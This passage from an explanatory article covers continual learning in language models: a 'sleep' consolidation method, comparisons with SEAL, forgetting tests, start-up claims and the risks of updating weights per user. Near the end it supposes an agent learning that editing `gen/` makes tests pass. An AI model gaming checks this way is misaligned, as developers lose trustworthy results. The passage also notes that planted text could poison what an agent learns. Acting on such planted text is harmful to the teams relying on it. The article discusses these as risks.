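3. It switches to the new version and clears the small groups that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block, which frees them for reuse.

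In the two-task example, this is like letting s rise to 3 and then adding a new weight of −2 for task A, which brings the answer back from 5 to 3. This method adds weights to hold new knowledge, while most others try to fit it into the same number of weights. In practice, the researchers build in the spare weights from the start and activate them when needed, so their number is limited.

Matching the teacher's probabilities gave the student the knowledge, but the student did not use it well. The researchers therefore added an exercise in which the student completes passages that the teacher has written. The reward is

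r = γ × (1 if the meaning is the same, otherwise 0) + (1 − γ) × (1 − z / L)

where z is the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, L is the length of the longer text, and γ sets the balance. The second part drops to zero if the texts differ too much. If γ is one half, a completion that has the right meaning but needs 5 edits in 20 tokens earns 0.875.

The second part of sleep, called dreaming, extends SEAL. The model writes practice texts about the new material while the system switches on some randomly chosen parts of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the texts that would change the weights most and a few random ones. It trains a temporary copy of the model on each and rewards the texts that improve the copy's results.

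Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's test of learning from passages, with these results:

| Method | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep, four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Dreaming accounts for most of the improvement, and the full system is only two or three points ahead of SEAL. The lead is also small on a set of visual puzzles, where sleep succeeded 80 per cent of the time and SEAL 72.5 per cent. SEAL made 40 attempts, five at each of eight puzzles, so if sleep made the same number, it succeeded three more times. In competition mathematics, consolidation raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8 to 79.2 per cent on one test and from 68.1 to 69.0 per cent on another.

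The evidence on forgetting is more impressive. The researchers gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in their earlier training, and had them translate into English. When the models were given one language after the other, a model that relied on its context alone lost most of its gains. Hope with three stages of consolidation scored almost as well as when it was given each language separately, and versions with fewer stages did worse. Hope also did best at learning new categories of text in sequence, and it found facts almost perfectly in inputs of up to 10 million tokens.

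There was still a trade-off between remembering and adapting, since the model retained less when its slowest block changed more often. Two languages are also few compared with what an engineer learns over a career. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and none of the tests involved months of work or a rule that the model had to follow while doing something else. A developer would want to know whether the agent still stayed out of `gen/` after the hundredth sleep, and whether it could still write good SQL.

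### Two start-ups' claims

Some people working on continual learning are more confident than these results justify. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The proposed cure draws on continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network. Sutton has a stake in this claim because he co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

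The best-known tests of the algorithm, by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), concern a related problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things after long training. Keeping a network able to learn doesn't by itself protect what it already knows, so these tests are not evidence that the algorithm prevents forgetting in large language models.

Engram is closer to the developer's situation. Its founders say it trains a separate model for each customer team on the team's documents and conversations with agents, mostly through adapters. They name Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey as partners. The aim is to give the model as much knowledge of a company as an employee has after several years. Biderman says such a model can use a hundredth of the tokens because it doesn't have to search for and reread the same material.

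These are also the company's own claims, and the founders give no measurements of accuracy or forgetting in the interview. Even the founders would keep notes. Biderman compares them to an employee's sticky notes, which remain useful, and says the hard part is deciding what to put in the weights and what to leave outside. Engram also needs direct access to a model's weights, so it works most easily with open models.

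### Should a model learn from each user?

As of late 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have deployed a general model whose weights change with each user's work. Google Research writes that language models "remain largely static" once deployed, even as it announces the sleep framework. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also uses the word "dreaming", for a process that organises and corrects Claude's memory. Anthropic files the article under context engineering, so the process probably edits stored text rather than the weights. Companies do train later models on some customers' conversations, but they pool many people's data for a model that everyone shares.

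The best argument for training on each user's work is that it might give an agent some of the tacit knowledge that notes leave out. A rule in the weights also can't drop out of a summary, and the agent doesn't have to reread it at every step. So far, though, the experiments have mostly taught models facts and well-defined skills. In the test with Wikipedia articles, putting the right article in the context did slightly better than the best training method.

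Training also makes mistakes harder to find. If the agent learns from Monday's session that editing `gen/` makes tests pass, the developer has no line of text to find and correct. Someone who can plant text in a project's documents or bug reports might also influence what the agent learns, and the effect would outlast the text. Three recent models improved at a board game with practice while their weights stayed fixed. Some learning from experience is therefore possible without retraining, which weakens the case for accepting these risks.

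Retraining a model on each session also makes safety testing harder, and this problem becomes more serious as the methods improve. Epoch AI points out that if a model can learn unfamiliar tasks after release, it is harder to tell beforehand whether it will have dangerous capabilities. For example, a laboratory might find that a model can't help with a cyberattack, but a customer might then train it on months of security work. The same concern applies to a model that learns through notes, but the provider can read or delete the notes, and can still run the model it originally tested without them.

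As a compromise, a provider could collect a week of a team's work, train a new adapter on it overnight and run a fixed set of tests before putting the adapter into service. If the agent had become worse at SQL or had started editing `gen/`, the provider could go back to the previous week's adapter. Such tests would catch the loss of known abilities fairly well, but they would be less reliable at catching new and dangerous abilities, because the provider would have to guess what each team's work might have taught its model and repeat the search every week.
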